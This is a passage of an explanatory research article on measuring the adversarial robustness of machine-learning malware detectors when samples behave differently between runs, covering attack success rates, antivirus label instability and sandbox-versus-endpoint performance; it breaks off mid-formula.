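# Testing the adversarial robustness of malware detectors when the same sample behaves differently from run to run

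## What is the ground truth in a malware robustness test, and why can it change between runs?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords, encrypting a victim's files for ransom, or giving an outsider control of a machine. A malware detector classifies files, or the behaviour of running programs, as malicious or benign. Many detectors now use machine learning models, which developers train on large collections of known malware and ordinary software to classify new files. An adversarial robustness test measures how well such a detector detects malware altered to evade it. The tester takes malware samples that the detector catches, alters them, submits the altered versions and counts how often the detector classifies them as benign.

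The count is simple when each file has one verdict, but less so when the detector uses a program's behavior while running, because the same file can behave differently from run to run.

### Detectors, traces and success rates

A static detector classifies a file without running it, using features such as its raw bytes, header fields, imported system functions or, for an Android app, requested permissions. A behavioural detector classifies a trace, the recorded behaviour of one run, which is typically the sequence of calls the program made to the operating system to open files, start processes or contact servers. Most research traces come from a sandbox, which is an isolated, instrumented machine, rather than from an endpoint, which is a real user's computer. Here, a sample is one executable file, identified by its cryptographic hash, and a run is one execution of that file in one environment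 at one time.

An adversarial sample is malware modified so that a detector classifies it as benign while it keeps its malicious function. The altered executable must still start and work, which sets the field apart from the better-known work on images. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) points out that alterations to an image only have to escape the human eye.

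Most detectors give each program a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The threshold determines both the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of malware flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of benign programs flagged. Benign programs vastly outnumber malware on ordinary computers, so even a low FPR can produce many false alarms. For example, a 1% FPR means 1,000 false alarms for an organisation with 100,000 distinct benign programs. Evaluators therefore choose the FPR first, set the threshold to match it, and report the TPR at that threshold.

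The usual summary of a robustness test is the attack success rate (ASR). Write $V_i = 1$ if the detector flags the original sample $i$, and $V'_i = 0$ if it classifies the modified version as benign. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of samples with } V_i = 1 \text{ and } V'_i = 0}{\text{number of samples with } V_i = 1}.$$

If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malware samples and 270 of those 900 evade it after modification, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%. The 100 samples it originally missed are not counted. The ASR also depends on the detection threshold. A lower false positive rate (FPR) requires a higher threshold, so a sample's score has to drop less to evade detection, and the same modifications usually succeed more often. ASRs are therefore hard to compare unless their FPRs are reported.

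The formula takes one verdict before modification and one after, so researchers who run each sample several times must decide what to count. Papers differ on whether they count samples or runs. A modified sample that passes in one run out of ten counts as a full success if any passing run is enough, but as a tenth of a success if each run is counted separately.

### Altering numbers and altering files

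In a feature-space test, the tester changes the detector's numerical input without modifying the file. A problem-space test produces a real modified file and, if the detector is behavioural, runs it again. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally describes how the two relate.

In their account, every object $z$ (here, a file) has a true label $y$, and a feature mapping $\varphi$ turns the object into a vector of numbers, $x = \varphi(z)$. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to that vector that makes the classifier output a target class $t$, here "benign". Let $f_t$ be the highest score of any other class minus the score of $t$; the attack succeeds if $f_t(x + \delta) < 0$. The change must satisfy a set of constraints $\Omega$, for instance that features may be added but not removed.

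A problem-space attack looks instead for a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ that turns $z$ into a real object $\mathbf{T}(z)$ which the classifier gets wrong. Pierazzi and colleagues require its designer to state four things:

- the available transformations, such as adding code but never removing it;
- the preserved semantics, meaning what the object must still do, together with a suite of tests that checks it;
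- plausibility, or whether the result would look normal to a human inspector;
- robustness to preprocessing, i.e. whether a simple clean-up step such as deleting unused code would undo the attack.

Adding code to a real file to obtain one feature also adds others, because the code needs parameters and supporting libraries. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, $\eta$. The detector therefore actually receives $x + \delta + \eta$, and the side effects can push its score in either direction.

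Two theorems follow. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under $\Omega$. It is guaranteed to exist if the attacker also has, for every permitted feature change, a valid transformation that produces exactly that change. Images nearly meet this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but software generally does not. An exhaustive feature-space search that finds no attack therefore rules out a real one, but a successful search does not show that any working file has the altered features.

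The formalism assumes that $\varphi$ depends only on the file. This is correct for DREBIN, the static Android classifier that the paper attacks, because one file always gives one vector. A behavioural detector uses a trace, which also depends on the state of the machine, the clock, the replies from the network and the order in which threads execute. If $\omega$ represents all these run conditions, the features become $\varphi(z, \omega)$. The success condition $f_t < 0$ can then hold in one run of a modified file and fail in the next, so success becomes a probability. A feature-space test on a behavioural detector has a related weakness, because it edits one recorded trace and the next run of the file may not produce that trace.

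The semantics condition has the same problem. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues define the original and modified files as equivalent if they agree on every test in a suite. In a typical test, both files must produce exactly the same output for a given input. A program whose behaviour varies from run to run could fail such a test even when compared with itself.

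### Three facts under one name

In machine learning, ground truth means the correct answer against which an evaluator scores the model. A malware robustness test has three candidates for it:

- the file label: whether this file is malware;
- the run behaviour: what the file did in a particular run;
- the preserved function: whether the modified file still does what the original did.

A program contacts a server and waits for commands. On Monday the server answers, and the program copies documents and uploads them. On Tuesday the server is down, so the program tries to connect twice and exits. On Wednesday a tester modifies the file and runs the new version once. The server is still down, the trace is a few dozen calls long, and the behavioural detector returns "benign".

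The file label is malicious for the original and, if it still works, for the modified version. The run behaviour on Wednesday was harmless. Whether the modification preserved the file's function is unknown, because Wednesday's trace resembles Tuesday's and looks nothing like Monday's, but a broken file might have left much the same trace. A tester who scores against the file label records a successful evasion, while one who scores against the run behaviour records a correct verdict. A tester who requires preserved function can't record a result yet.

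There is a good case that the "benign" verdict was an error. A defender wants to know whether to leave the file on the machine, and this file will steal documents as soon as the server comes back. The label therefore belongs to the file and stays the same even when a run is idle. If evaluators excused every idle run, malware that stays idle whenever someone observes it would never count as a miss, and the test would overstate how well detectors handle the samples that cause the most trouble.

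However, a behavioural detector receives only the trace, and many legitimate programs also fail to reach a server and exit. If benign and malicious files produce the same short trace, no threshold can separate them, and a detector that flagged such traces would produce false positives. Similarly, a developer who copies the file's label onto every one of its traces trains the model to treat a failed connection as a sign of malware. The malware also harmed no one on Wednesday, so it is odd to credit the modification with a success.

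The disagreement mostly goes away once the evaluator separates the question of how often the detector catches the file from the question of whether the modification let the malware do its work undetected. An idle run counts as a miss for the first question, whatever caused it, but not as a success for the second, because the malware did no work. If idle runs are included in a single ASR without being marked, the evaluator can't use it to answer either question.

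### Notation, and what can vary for which detector

We need a few symbols to keep the questions separate. All the probabilities below are for one version of the detector, at one threshold, in one environment, and they may differ on another sandbox.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $z_i$, $z'_i$ | original sample $i$ and its modified version |
| $X_{ij}$, $X'_{ij}$ | trace of run $j$ of the original and of the modified version |
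| $V_{ij}$, $V'_{ij}$ | verdict on that run: 1 for malicious, 0 for benign |
| $F_{ij}$, $F'_{ij}$ | 1 if the malicious function took place in that run, otherwise 0 |
| $d_i = P(V_{ij} = 1)$ | per-run detection probability of the original |
| $p_i = P(V'_{ij} = 0)$ | per-run evasion probability of the modified version |
| $w_i = P(V'_{ij} = 0 \text{ and } F'_{ij} = 1)$ | per-run probability of a working evasion |

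A working evasion is a run in which the detector returns "benign" and the malicious function takes place. Measuring the rates of these two events separately and multiplying them can give a badly wrong estimate of how often they occur together. Suppose a modified sample stays idle in 30% of its runs, and the detector flags every active run and passes every idle one. Then $p_i = 0.3$, and the function takes place in 70% of runs. The product is 0.21, but the true value of $w_i$ is zero because the detector flagged every run in which the function took place.

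Most of this is simpler for a static detector. Its input is the file, which does not change between runs, so $d_i$ and $p_i$ are each normally 0 or 1, and one scan settles the verdict. $F'_{ij}$ can still vary, because checking that the modified file works means running it. If the detector passes a modified file whose malicious function appears in 60% of runs, then $w_i = 0.6$. If the original file's malicious function also appears in about 60% of runs, the modification probably did no damage.

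With a behavioural detector, the verdict and the sample's function both vary between runs, often for the same reason. If a server is unreachable, the sample doesn't make its harmful calls, and the detector lacks the evidence it needs. Of the three ground truths, only the file label stays the same between runs, and in research datasets even the label is stable only over short periods.

### Labels from antivirus engines also change

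Researchers rarely check by hand whether a file is malware. Most send it to VirusTotal, an online service that scans it with about 70 antivirus engines and returns each engine's verdict. They then apply a threshold, such as "malware if at least four engines flag it".

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of how these verdicts change. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows files daily for 396 days. Users had first submitted the files on 31 August 2018, and about half had at least one detection. Across 65 engines, the researchers recorded 2,571,809 flips, or changes of verdict between consecutive observations. Of these, 1,760,484 were part of glitches in which an engine changed its verdict and then changed it back at the next scan.

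The effect of the flips depends on the threshold. With a threshold of one engine, 41.6% of the files were malware on some days and benign on others. With two engines, the share fell to 3.1%. It stayed below 10% for thresholds up to 31, then rose, reaching 45.0% at 50. The 41.6% comes from a deliberately mixed set of brand-new files and would presumably be lower for well-known malware. Still, Zhu and colleagues found that 104 of the 115 papers they surveyed took a single snapshot. Of the 93 papers whose labelling method they could identify, 50 used a threshold of one.

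Static verdicts may not always be repeatable. Zhu and colleagues found that two thirds of the verdict flips coincided with an engine update. But in 380,807 cases, 15% of the total, the same engine with the same version number and update date gave two different verdicts on the same file, and they had no good explanation. VirusTotal runs many copies of each engine on a distributed service, so this is weak evidence about a detector that a tester runs locally. It is still reason enough to scan a few files twice before assuming that $d_i$ and $p_i$ are 0 or 1.

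Later measurements have found the same instability in other collections. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) analysed 328 million reports on 235 million samples from one year of the service's feed, which took in about a million new samples a day. It found that 0.3% of new samples had no detections at first but were later detected by several engines.

For *LAMDA*, a benchmark of Android apps from 2013 to 2025, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) rechecked 369,906 apps that at least four engines had originally flagged. Their yearly figures add up to 2,985 apps (0.8%) that now count as benign, though the share was 5.19% for apps from 2017. The number of engines flagging an app changed far more often than its label did. It rose for 53% of the apps, fell for 16% and stayed the same for 30%. All of these apps had originally met the four-engine threshold,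 which helps explain why so few changed label.

Sometimes the set of engines changes too. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares VirusTotal reports from 27 September and 8 November 2019. In those six weeks, VirusTotal dropped engines that had correctly flagged two malicious apps. The number of engines flagging another app stayed the same only because one engine switched its verdict to malicious while another switched to benign.

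The common remedy for unstable labels is to wait. *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark dataset for malware classifiers, uses the newest verdicts from VirusTotal, which was queried again at least 90 days after the first query. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) uses a threshold of ten engines and assumes that labels settle after about a year. Zhu and colleagues found that the verdicts of individual engines do not settle even then, but a threshold of ten is well within the range where the combined label is stable. In their data, the choice of threshold does more for stability than waiting. Waiting also gives engines time to recognise malware that they missed at first.

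A stable label can still be wrong, as Zhu and colleagues stress. To check the engines' accuracy, they needed malware whose status did not depend on any engine, so they made 120 new samples by obfuscating known ransomware and ran each one by hand in a virtual machine to confirm that it still carried out its malicious actions. This confirmed both the file's label and its preserved function, but the manual work kept the set small. It shows that a given sample can carry out those actions, but not how often it does.

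The labelling threshold also affects the ASR. When Haque and colleagues raised their threshold from four engines to ten, the number of malware samples in their dataset fell by 58%, and the remaining samples were further from the benign apps in plots of the feature data. With the same detector and modifications, a robustness test on the smaller set would probably give a lower ASR, because it would lack the borderline samples, which are presumably the easiest to get misclassified as benign. Repeating the test does not correct a wrong label. If a harmless file is labelled as malware, and the detector flags the original but not the modified version, the result still counts towards the ASR as a successful attack.

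## How much does one sample's behaviour vary, and why?

How much a sample's behaviour changes between runs depends on where and when it is run again. Variation within an environment is the difference between repeated runs in the same sandbox, restored to its starting state each time. Variation across environments is the difference between runs on separate machines, or on dates far enough apart, such as a few weeks, for the outside world to have changed.

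Suppose a detector flags half of all runs of sample A and half of all runs of sample B. Sample A attacks at random, in about half of its runs on any machine. Sample B attacks in every run on an old version of Windows that half the machines have, and never on other versions. Ten runs in one sandbox will almost certainly show that A's behaviour varies. For B, they will give ten identical verdicts, either all "malicious" or all "benign", depending on the sandbox's version of Windows.

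Let $d_i(e)$ be the per-run detection probability of sample $i$ in environment $e$. The variance of a verdict from a randomly chosen environment then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(V_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[d_i(e)\,(1-d_i(e))\big] + \mathrm{Var}_e\big(d_i(e)\big).$$

The first term in the sum is the average variation within environments, and the second is the variation across them. The total is 0.25 for both samples, but it lies entirely within environments for A and entirely across them for B. A tester who uses only one sandbox learns nothing about variation across environments, however many times they repeat the run.

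### Action counts on 5.4 million computers

Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, analysed 7.6 million traces that an antivirus company's software recorded on 5.4 million Windows computers in 113 countries during 2018. Users started the programs themselves, and the company did not know at the time which were malicious. The researchers labelled the files in 2019 from VirusTotal reports. They kept 2,424 malware samples, 1,621 potentially unwanted programs (such as adware) and 22,443 benign programs, each of which had run on at least ten machines.

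They described each run as a trace, a list of actions such as creating a file or changing a setting in the Windows registry, with parameters such as the file's name. Traces had 150 actions on average. To measure how much a sample's action count varied between machines, they mainly used the interquartile range (IQR), which is the 75th percentile of the counts from all of the sample's runs minus the 25th.

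Avllazagaj and colleagues' worked example is AutoPico, a tool for pirating Windows, with 62 traces. It created four files in 52 runs. In six runs it failed to execute correctly and created two, and in the other four it created 17, 19, 19 and 20. The 25th and 75th percentiles are both 4, so the interquartile range (IQR) is 0. The standard deviation is about 3.7, but it drops to 0.61 without the four largest counts. They preferred the IQR because a few odd machines, such as one that shuts down halfway through a run or holds an unusual number of files, have little effect on it.

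The IQR is less useful for testing robustness because it can miss infrequent failures. AutoPico failed in six of 62 runs, nearly 10%, but its IQR does not reflect this. If the program were malware and a detector classified only those six short traces as benign, the sample would escape detection in about one run in ten while still having an IQR of zero.

The median IQR was 59 actions for malware, 19.25 for unwanted programs and 8 for benign programs. For half of the malware samples, the longest quarter of runs had at least 59 more actions than the shortest quarter. (An appendix table gives 39 instead of 59, which may be a misprint, since its other medians agree closely with the main text.) These figures cover only runs at most a week apart, so differences between machines should explain more of the variation than differences in date. Benign programs also varied, and 57% of them had an IQR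 above 5, compared with 92% of the malware. The gap between malware and the other two groups was widest for file creation, where the median IQR was about 34 for malware and below 3 for the others.

Parameters varied even more than counts. The researchers compared them with the Jaccard index, which is the number of values that a set of runs share divided by the number of distinct values across those runs. For complete values, such as a full file path, the index across machines was 0 for all three kinds of program, and only file extensions recurred everywhere. This is partly because the researchers left machine-specific text in place, and a path containing the user's name differs on almost every computer. Overall, half of the malware samples had only 8% of their parameters in common across all executions.

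For one sample of the Glupteba malware, the number of files created had an IQR of 0 across machines, but no file name appeared on all of them. The sample also created mutexes, which are named locks that programs use to coordinate their work. One mutex name appeared on every machine and two others on only half of them. A detector that counted created files would have received much the same input from most machines, while one that used file names would have received input that differed from machine to machine.

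### Different machines and different weeks

To measure the effect of time, Avllazagaj and colleagues compared runs on the same machine in successive weeks. A week after its first run, an average malware sample left out six actions it had performed before, and about one new action appeared each week. The researchers concluded that a run on another machine usually adds more information than a run on another day. They measured variation between machines as a spread over all machines, though, and variation over time as a count of changes from one week to the next, so the two figures are on different scales. Some actions may also have been missing because nobody had cleaned the computers between runs, so malware that had already installed itself did not need to create the same files again. Restoring a sandbox before each run removes this effect.

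When parameters were included, changes in behaviour over time distinguished malware from benign software more sharply. Benign programs that used different names on different machines mostly reused the same names when they ran again on the same machine. At least half of the malware samples did not reuse their file names, directories or registry values, and a quarter executed at least one new command.

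The researchers then looked for which parts of each sample's behaviour were stable. They split parameters into tokens, such as the individual folder names in a path, and checked how many of the sample's other runs contained a token from the traces collected so far. File names from a single trace matched 82% of runs on average, and file paths matched 77%. Coverage levelled off at around 90% of runs or more, after three machines for file names, four for command lines and seven for file paths. But collecting every malicious file-name token for 90% of the malware took 39 traces.

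Three to seven machines are therefore enough for the writer of a detection rule, who needs to find behaviour that recurs. A robustness tester has to estimate how often the detector's verdict changes, which may take a different number of runs.

For repeats over time, the researchers recommend an interval of three to four weeks. They took a second trace from the same machine between one and four weeks after the first and added its tokens to the rule. Three weeks gave the best coverage for file names, while for command lines the larger gain came in the fourth week. Median coverage hardly changed, and most of the improvement was in the samples with the worst coverage.

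Variation on this scale can change the output of an automated tool. Avllazagaj and colleagues took four traces of each malware sample, all from the same week but from different machines, and grouped them with a 2007 method for sorting malware into families. Traces of the same file ought to fall into the same cluster. All four did for 67% of the samples, but 27% of the samples were split across two clusters, 5% across three and 1% across four. An analyst with one trace per sample could not have noticed the problem. A current detector may be more or less sensitive to the same differences than the 2007 method.

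### Repeated runs in the same sandbox

Endpoint data of this kind mixes variation within an environment with variation between environments, because most runs of a sample took place on different computers. Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti separated the two in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011). Their system, DISARM, detects malware that behaves differently in different sandboxes. To tell such differences from ordinary randomness, they ran each of 1,686 samples three times in each of four sandboxes. The sandboxes used two monitoring methods and three Windows installations, one of them in German.

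One study counted persistent changes, such as writing to a file or the registry, or starting a service. Within any one sandbox, 23% to 26% of the samples left at least one different persistent change among their three runs. Between any two sandboxes, the share was 43% to 46%, and 59% of the samples behaved differently in at least one sandbox. An earlier study had treated any such difference as a sign that malware was evading analysis. By that rule, about a quarter of these samples would count as evasive even when rerun in the same sandbox.

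Three runs can miss rare behaviour. If a sample behaves unusually in one run out of ten, all three runs will look normal about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). The comparison also ignored network activity. The true share of samples that vary is therefore probably higher than a quarter, although many of the differences are trivial, such as a temporary file with a random name.

Lindorfer and colleagues removed such spurious differences by normalising the traces before comparing them. They

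- deleted actions that ordinary programs such as Notepad also produced in the same sandbox;
- replaced user names, hardware identifiers and language-dependent folder names with general terms;
- replaced a file name with a placeholder if the folder, extension and actions were the same in every run and only the name changed;
- merged repeated operations, such as infecting every program in a folder, into one;
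- ignored actions that would be impossible or unnecessary on the other Windows installation, such as deleting a file that exists only on one of them.

They then calculated the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. Suppose two runs make ten changes each. Nine are the same in both runs, and the tenth creates a file with a random name. The runs share nine of 11 distinct changes, so the distance is $1 - 9/11$, or about 0.18. If a placeholder replaces the random name, the distance is 0.

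The distance between two traces of the same unmodified sample is its self-distance. DISARM uses the largest self-distance in each sandbox as a baseline. For sandboxes $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$E_{ab} = D_{ab} - \max(S_a, S_b),$$

where $D_{ab}$ is the largest distance between a run in $a$ and a run in $b$, and $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the largest self-distances. DISARM flags a sample if its score for any pair exceeds 0.4. Suppose a sample's runs differ by up to 0.6 between two sandboxes. If they also differ by up to 0.3 within one of them, the score is 0.3 and DISARM does not flag the sample. If the runs within each sandbox are identical, the score is 0.6 and it does.

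After normalisation, 431 samples (26%) exceeded the threshold, compared with the 59% that differed under the cruder rule. The researchers also inspected a separate set of 185 samples by hand. Only 8% of these had a self-distance above 0.1 after normalisation, and they varied because of events such as crashes that happened in some runs but not others.

Normalising traces makes sense for checking whether a program did the same thing twice. But it can mislead a tester about whether the detector will return the same verdict, because a detector that uses raw file names receives a different input each time a name changes. The tester should therefore compare behaviour on normalised traces but give the detector the input it would normally receive.

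Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, later collected traces from two commercial sandboxes and compared them with the 2018 endpoint traces. They used normalised compression distance, which measures how much smaller two traces become when compressed together instead of separately. The distance is close to 0 for near-identical traces and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Where the table has two figures, they are for the two sandboxes.

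| Malware family or publisher | Within one sandbox | Between the two sandboxes | Between endpoints | Between sandbox and endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry (ransomware) | 0.16, 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| Emotet (banking trojan) | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65, 0.53 |
| Khalesi (information stealer) | 0.33, 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.62, 0.57 |
| Opera (benign) | 0.05, 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70, 0.75 |
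| Roblox (benign) | 0.18, 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67, 0.69 |

In every row, traces from the same sandbox are the most alike, though only by a small margin for Emotet. Each row pools different files from one family or publisher, so the figures include differences between files as well as between runs. The distance between runs of a single file would presumably be lower. The benign programs differ more between endpoints than the malware does, whereas the malware varies more when measured by action counts. One likely reason is that compression distance is also affected by names, and Avllazagaj and colleagues found that benign programs, too, use different names on different machines.

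### Causes, and how to expose them

Neither the endpoint study nor DISARM identifies the cause of each difference, but their case studies and later work cover most of the possible causes. Testers can usefully sort these causes by what has to change before the effect becomes visible.

| Cause | Do repeats in the same sandbox reveal it? | What else to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and threads | Yes | System load |
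| Random names | Yes | Nothing |
| Payloads that fire only by chance | Yes, with enough runs | Nothing |
| System version, privileges and installed software | No | The machine |
| Deliberate environment checks | Rarely | The sandbox, or a physical machine |
| User interaction | Only if the simulated input varies | The input |
| Network and control servers | Only if the connection comes and goes | The date or the network set-up |
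| Elapsed time | Rarely | The date or the length of the run |

**Scheduling and chance.** The operating system decides which thread of a program runs next, so calls from two threads can interleave differently in each run. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the causes of differences between runs, along with other running programs, the state of the system and malware that chooses its path at random. Reordering calls can change the input to a detector that reads call sequences, but it doesn't affect a count of calls. DISARM compares sets of changes, so its figure of about one sample in four does not include samples whose runs differ only in order.

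A sample's behaviour can depend on the machine it runs on. Ramnit, a worm in the 2018 data, used an exploit to gain higher privileges, which created a large number of mutexes. It did this only when it ran with ordinary user rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. With administrator rights, or on another version of Windows, it skipped the exploit and left a shorter trace. The IQR of its action count was 34, the number of those mutexes. Repeated runs with ordinary user rights on one vulnerable Windows 7 sandbox would produce the mutexes every time. Lindorfer and colleagues found a similar dependence on installed software. Of the 185 samples they inspected, ten needed Microsoft's .NET framework, which only one of their sandboxes had, and four did not work on German Windows.

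**Environment checks.** Some malware looks for signs of a sandbox and stays idle if it finds them. In the same set of 185, 17 samples evaded one of the monitoring methods and six evaded the other. The signs are mostly fixed properties of the sandbox, so the checks tend to give the same result in every run. A sample that is idle in all ten runs may therefore be active elsewhere. All four DISARM sandboxes also had similar network environments, so a sample that recognised the network could have stayed idle in all of them.

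**User interaction.** Kaya and colleagues describe a benign program, RobloxLauncher, that followed two main paths on endpoints. In some runs it downloaded many game files, and in others it started a process, presumably to launch the game. It did not launch the game in either of the two sandboxes. It downloaded the files in one, but in the other it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. A script that clicks the same button in every run will not trigger the missing path.

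**Network and time.** Before 18 January 2018, a coin miner in the endpoint data (malware that uses the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency) created configuration and log files and launched a mining program. On some machines it also created up to 14 temporary files. After that date all of this stopped. Another sample stopped downloading programs around the second week of April 2018 but continued its other actions. Repeated runs on a single afternoon would have made either sample look stable, but the behaviour recorded would have depended on whether that afternoon came before or after the change.

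Remote servers can also cause differences between consecutive runs. Genç, Lenzini and Sgandurra (2019), in *Case Study*, ran 112 suspected ransomware samples, then reran those that had shown no malicious activity, using the same virtual machine. One sample did no damage in the first run but encrypted the user's files in the second, and its sandbox severity score rose from 2.4 to 25, against an alarm threshold of 10. The researchers had restored the machine between runs, so no data stored there by the sample could have remained. They suspect that a remote server recognised the machine and sent a different instruction, but they did not reverse-engineer the program to check. A server failure during the first run could have produced the same result. Because they reran only the idle samples, the experiment cannot show how often an active sample becomes idle.

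### Newer systems and other platforms

The 2018 collection is the best source of data from real computers, but it is dated. Windows 7 accounted for 56% of it and Windows 10 for 35%. *Analysing malware variability in the real world* (2021), a blog post about the same data, predicts that variability has risen since then because malware has become more evasive, but presents no new measurements. The data also contains no network events, which Avllazagaj and colleagues expect to vary more than the actions they could measure.

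The choice of programs also matters, because the collection includes only files that the antivirus product's earlier defences could not classify. These files suit the study of a behavioural detector on an endpoint, which judges what the other defences leave over, but they are a less certain guide to samples from a public malware collection. Malware that produces a new file for every victim is missing because none of its hashes appeared on ten machines. Runs that the antivirus product cut short are also missing, because the researchers kept only programs that ended normally.

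In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) submitted 6,835 malware samples from 37 families to a Windows 10 sandbox with internet access. Only 1,793 (26%) called at least two different system functions; the sandbox recorded almost nothing for the rest. The share that passed this threshold was 94% for the Vidar family, 45% for NanoCore and zero for Phorpiex, whose 200 samples all quit within seconds after brief environment checks. Evasion can't explain all of the near-empty traces, because about 40% of the benign programs also fell below the threshold. The study recorded only one trace per sample, so it can't show whether a second run would have produced a fuller one. It suggests that a robustness test in a single sandbox could include many samples that hardly did anything even before modification.

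Most evidence from other platforms is about control servers. Malware for internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers often waits for commands from a server, and its operators tend to take their servers down quickly. The samples then stay dormant, as Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*. They cite an earlier system, RIoTMAN, which imitated the missing servers and got about 79% of 3,024 samples to start attacking or spreading. Their own system uses a language model to work out a sample's communication protocol and write a replacement server. With the Mirai malware, the replacement fully reproduced seven of ten types of attack.

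Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware*, varied the network while keeping the sample fixed. They ran Kinsing, a Linux cryptocurrency miner, under three conditions. When a simulated network sent simple dummy replies, Kinsing stopped early. With live internet access, it downloaded further components and began mining after 270 seconds, so a run of two or three minutes would have missed its main function. In the third condition, the sandbox had no internet access and supplied the files recorded during the live run. Kinsing's activity closely followed the live run until 270 seconds and then diverged. Kinsing received the miner but never started it, because it could not synchronise with its control server, and it tried 59 addresses that it had not contacted in the live run. Udeshi and colleagues describe only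 one run under each condition, so the experiment does not show whether Kinsing would have behaved the same way in a second live run.

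## Do scores measured in a sandbox hold on real computers?

If a sample behaves differently in a sandbox and on a user's computer, a detector may score it differently too. To measure this effect, Kaya and colleagues rebuilt three published behavioural detectors, then trained and tested them on traces from a single sandbox. The best caught about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The same design caught about 17% on endpoint traces, and about 49% when the researchers trained it on endpoint traces as well.

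### The comparison

The endpoint traces came from the 2018 antivirus collection described above. Kaya and colleagues used about a million of them, from 900 malware samples and 25,000 benign programs. For matching sandbox traces, they took lists of files from public malware collections of the period and downloaded traces that two sandboxes, Tencent's HABO and VirusTotal's, had recorded within six months of each file's first appearance. They couldn't produce these traces by running the old malware again, because much of it stops working once its servers disappear. The two sandboxes supplied traces for about 110,000 malware samples and 40,000 benign programs.

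The researchers kept only the types of action that all three sources recorded, such as creating files and processes. They trained the detectors on samples first seen before 1 April 2018 and tested them on later ones. One detector counts short sequences of neighbouring items in a trace (n-grams). The other two are neural networks that process the trace as text, one a hybrid design and the other built on attention.

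Some malware samples had over 400 endpoint traces. To count each sample once, the researchers randomly picked one trace per sample from the sample's first day, calculated the TPR, and averaged the result over 100 such draws. The endpoint figures therefore estimate the chance of catching a sample from a single run on a user's machine.

| Trained on | Tested on | N-gram | Hybrid | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
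| HABO | HABO | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| HABO | VirusTotal | 70.4% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| VirusTotal | VirusTotal | 92.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| VirusTotal | HABO | 48.5% | 31.8% | 32.7% |
| HABO | Endpoints | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| VirusTotal | Endpoints | 17.3% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would do in practice. For each row, the researchers trained many versions of each detector and averaged the 20 that did best on that row's own test set. A developer with no endpoint data would have to choose a version by its sandbox results. When Kaya and colleagues chose the n-gram versions that did best on the training sandbox, the endpoint TPR was 11.2% for HABO and 7.5% for VirusTotal. They also set the threshold separately for each test set, so that 1% of its benign programs triggered an alarm. A detector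 that kept its sandbox threshold could have a different FPR and TPR on endpoints.

A large antivirus company might get a TPR above 49%. The endpoint training set had only about 500 malware samples, and the TPR was still rising as the researchers added data. In that experiment, it rose from 35% with a quarter of the set to 46% with all of it. The researchers doubt that more data would close the gap. The endpoint test set was also small, with about 400 malware samples, and all of it came from one company's customers in 2018.

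Researchers still commonly test detectors on sandbox reports. *Trident* (2026) uses language models to detect malware based on reports downloaded from seven sandboxes, including HABO. Google's Gemini 3 flagged 96% of the malware and 9% of the benign programs from these reports. Kaya and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the same rates on endpoints.

### Harder samples and doubtful labels

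Part of the drop comes from which files the detector receives, rather than how they behave. A behavioural detector on an endpoint handles only the files that earlier defences left unclassified, and these tend to be harder to classify. Malware that belonged to no known family made up 23.8% of the endpoint malware but 4.8% of the sandbox malware.

To measure how much the mix of malware families matters, Kaya and colleagues resampled the HABO test set so that each family had the same share as on endpoints. The TPR of the n-gram detector fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. (The first figure is slightly below 95% because they used the versions that did best on endpoints.) The TPR on endpoints was 16.7%, so the change in families accounts for 30 of the 76.5 percentage points lost. Most of the loss for a sandbox-trained detector must have other causes, though some of it may come from harder samples within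 each family.

Benign programs were also harder to classify. Nearly all the Microsoft files in the endpoint test set were updates to Windows Defender, which make sensitive changes to a computer. The endpoint-trained detector scored a random malware trace higher than a random benign one 87.5% of the time, a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). When the benign traces came only from these updates, the AUC was 62.6%.

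Researchers often discard files on which antivirus engines disagree. When Kaya and colleagues dropped every sample flagged by 1 to 19 engines, the true positive rate of the same endpoint-trained detector rose from 49.5% to 66.9%.

Such borderline files are also the likeliest to have wrong labels. Kaya and colleagues counted a file as malware if more than five engines flagged it. By this rule, six of 19 training files from the game company Roblox were malware, while none of the 29 test files were. To limit the damage, the researchers gave borderline training files a label between 0 and 1:

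$$y_i = \min\left(\left(\frac{a_i}{20}\right)^{0.75},\, 1\right),$$

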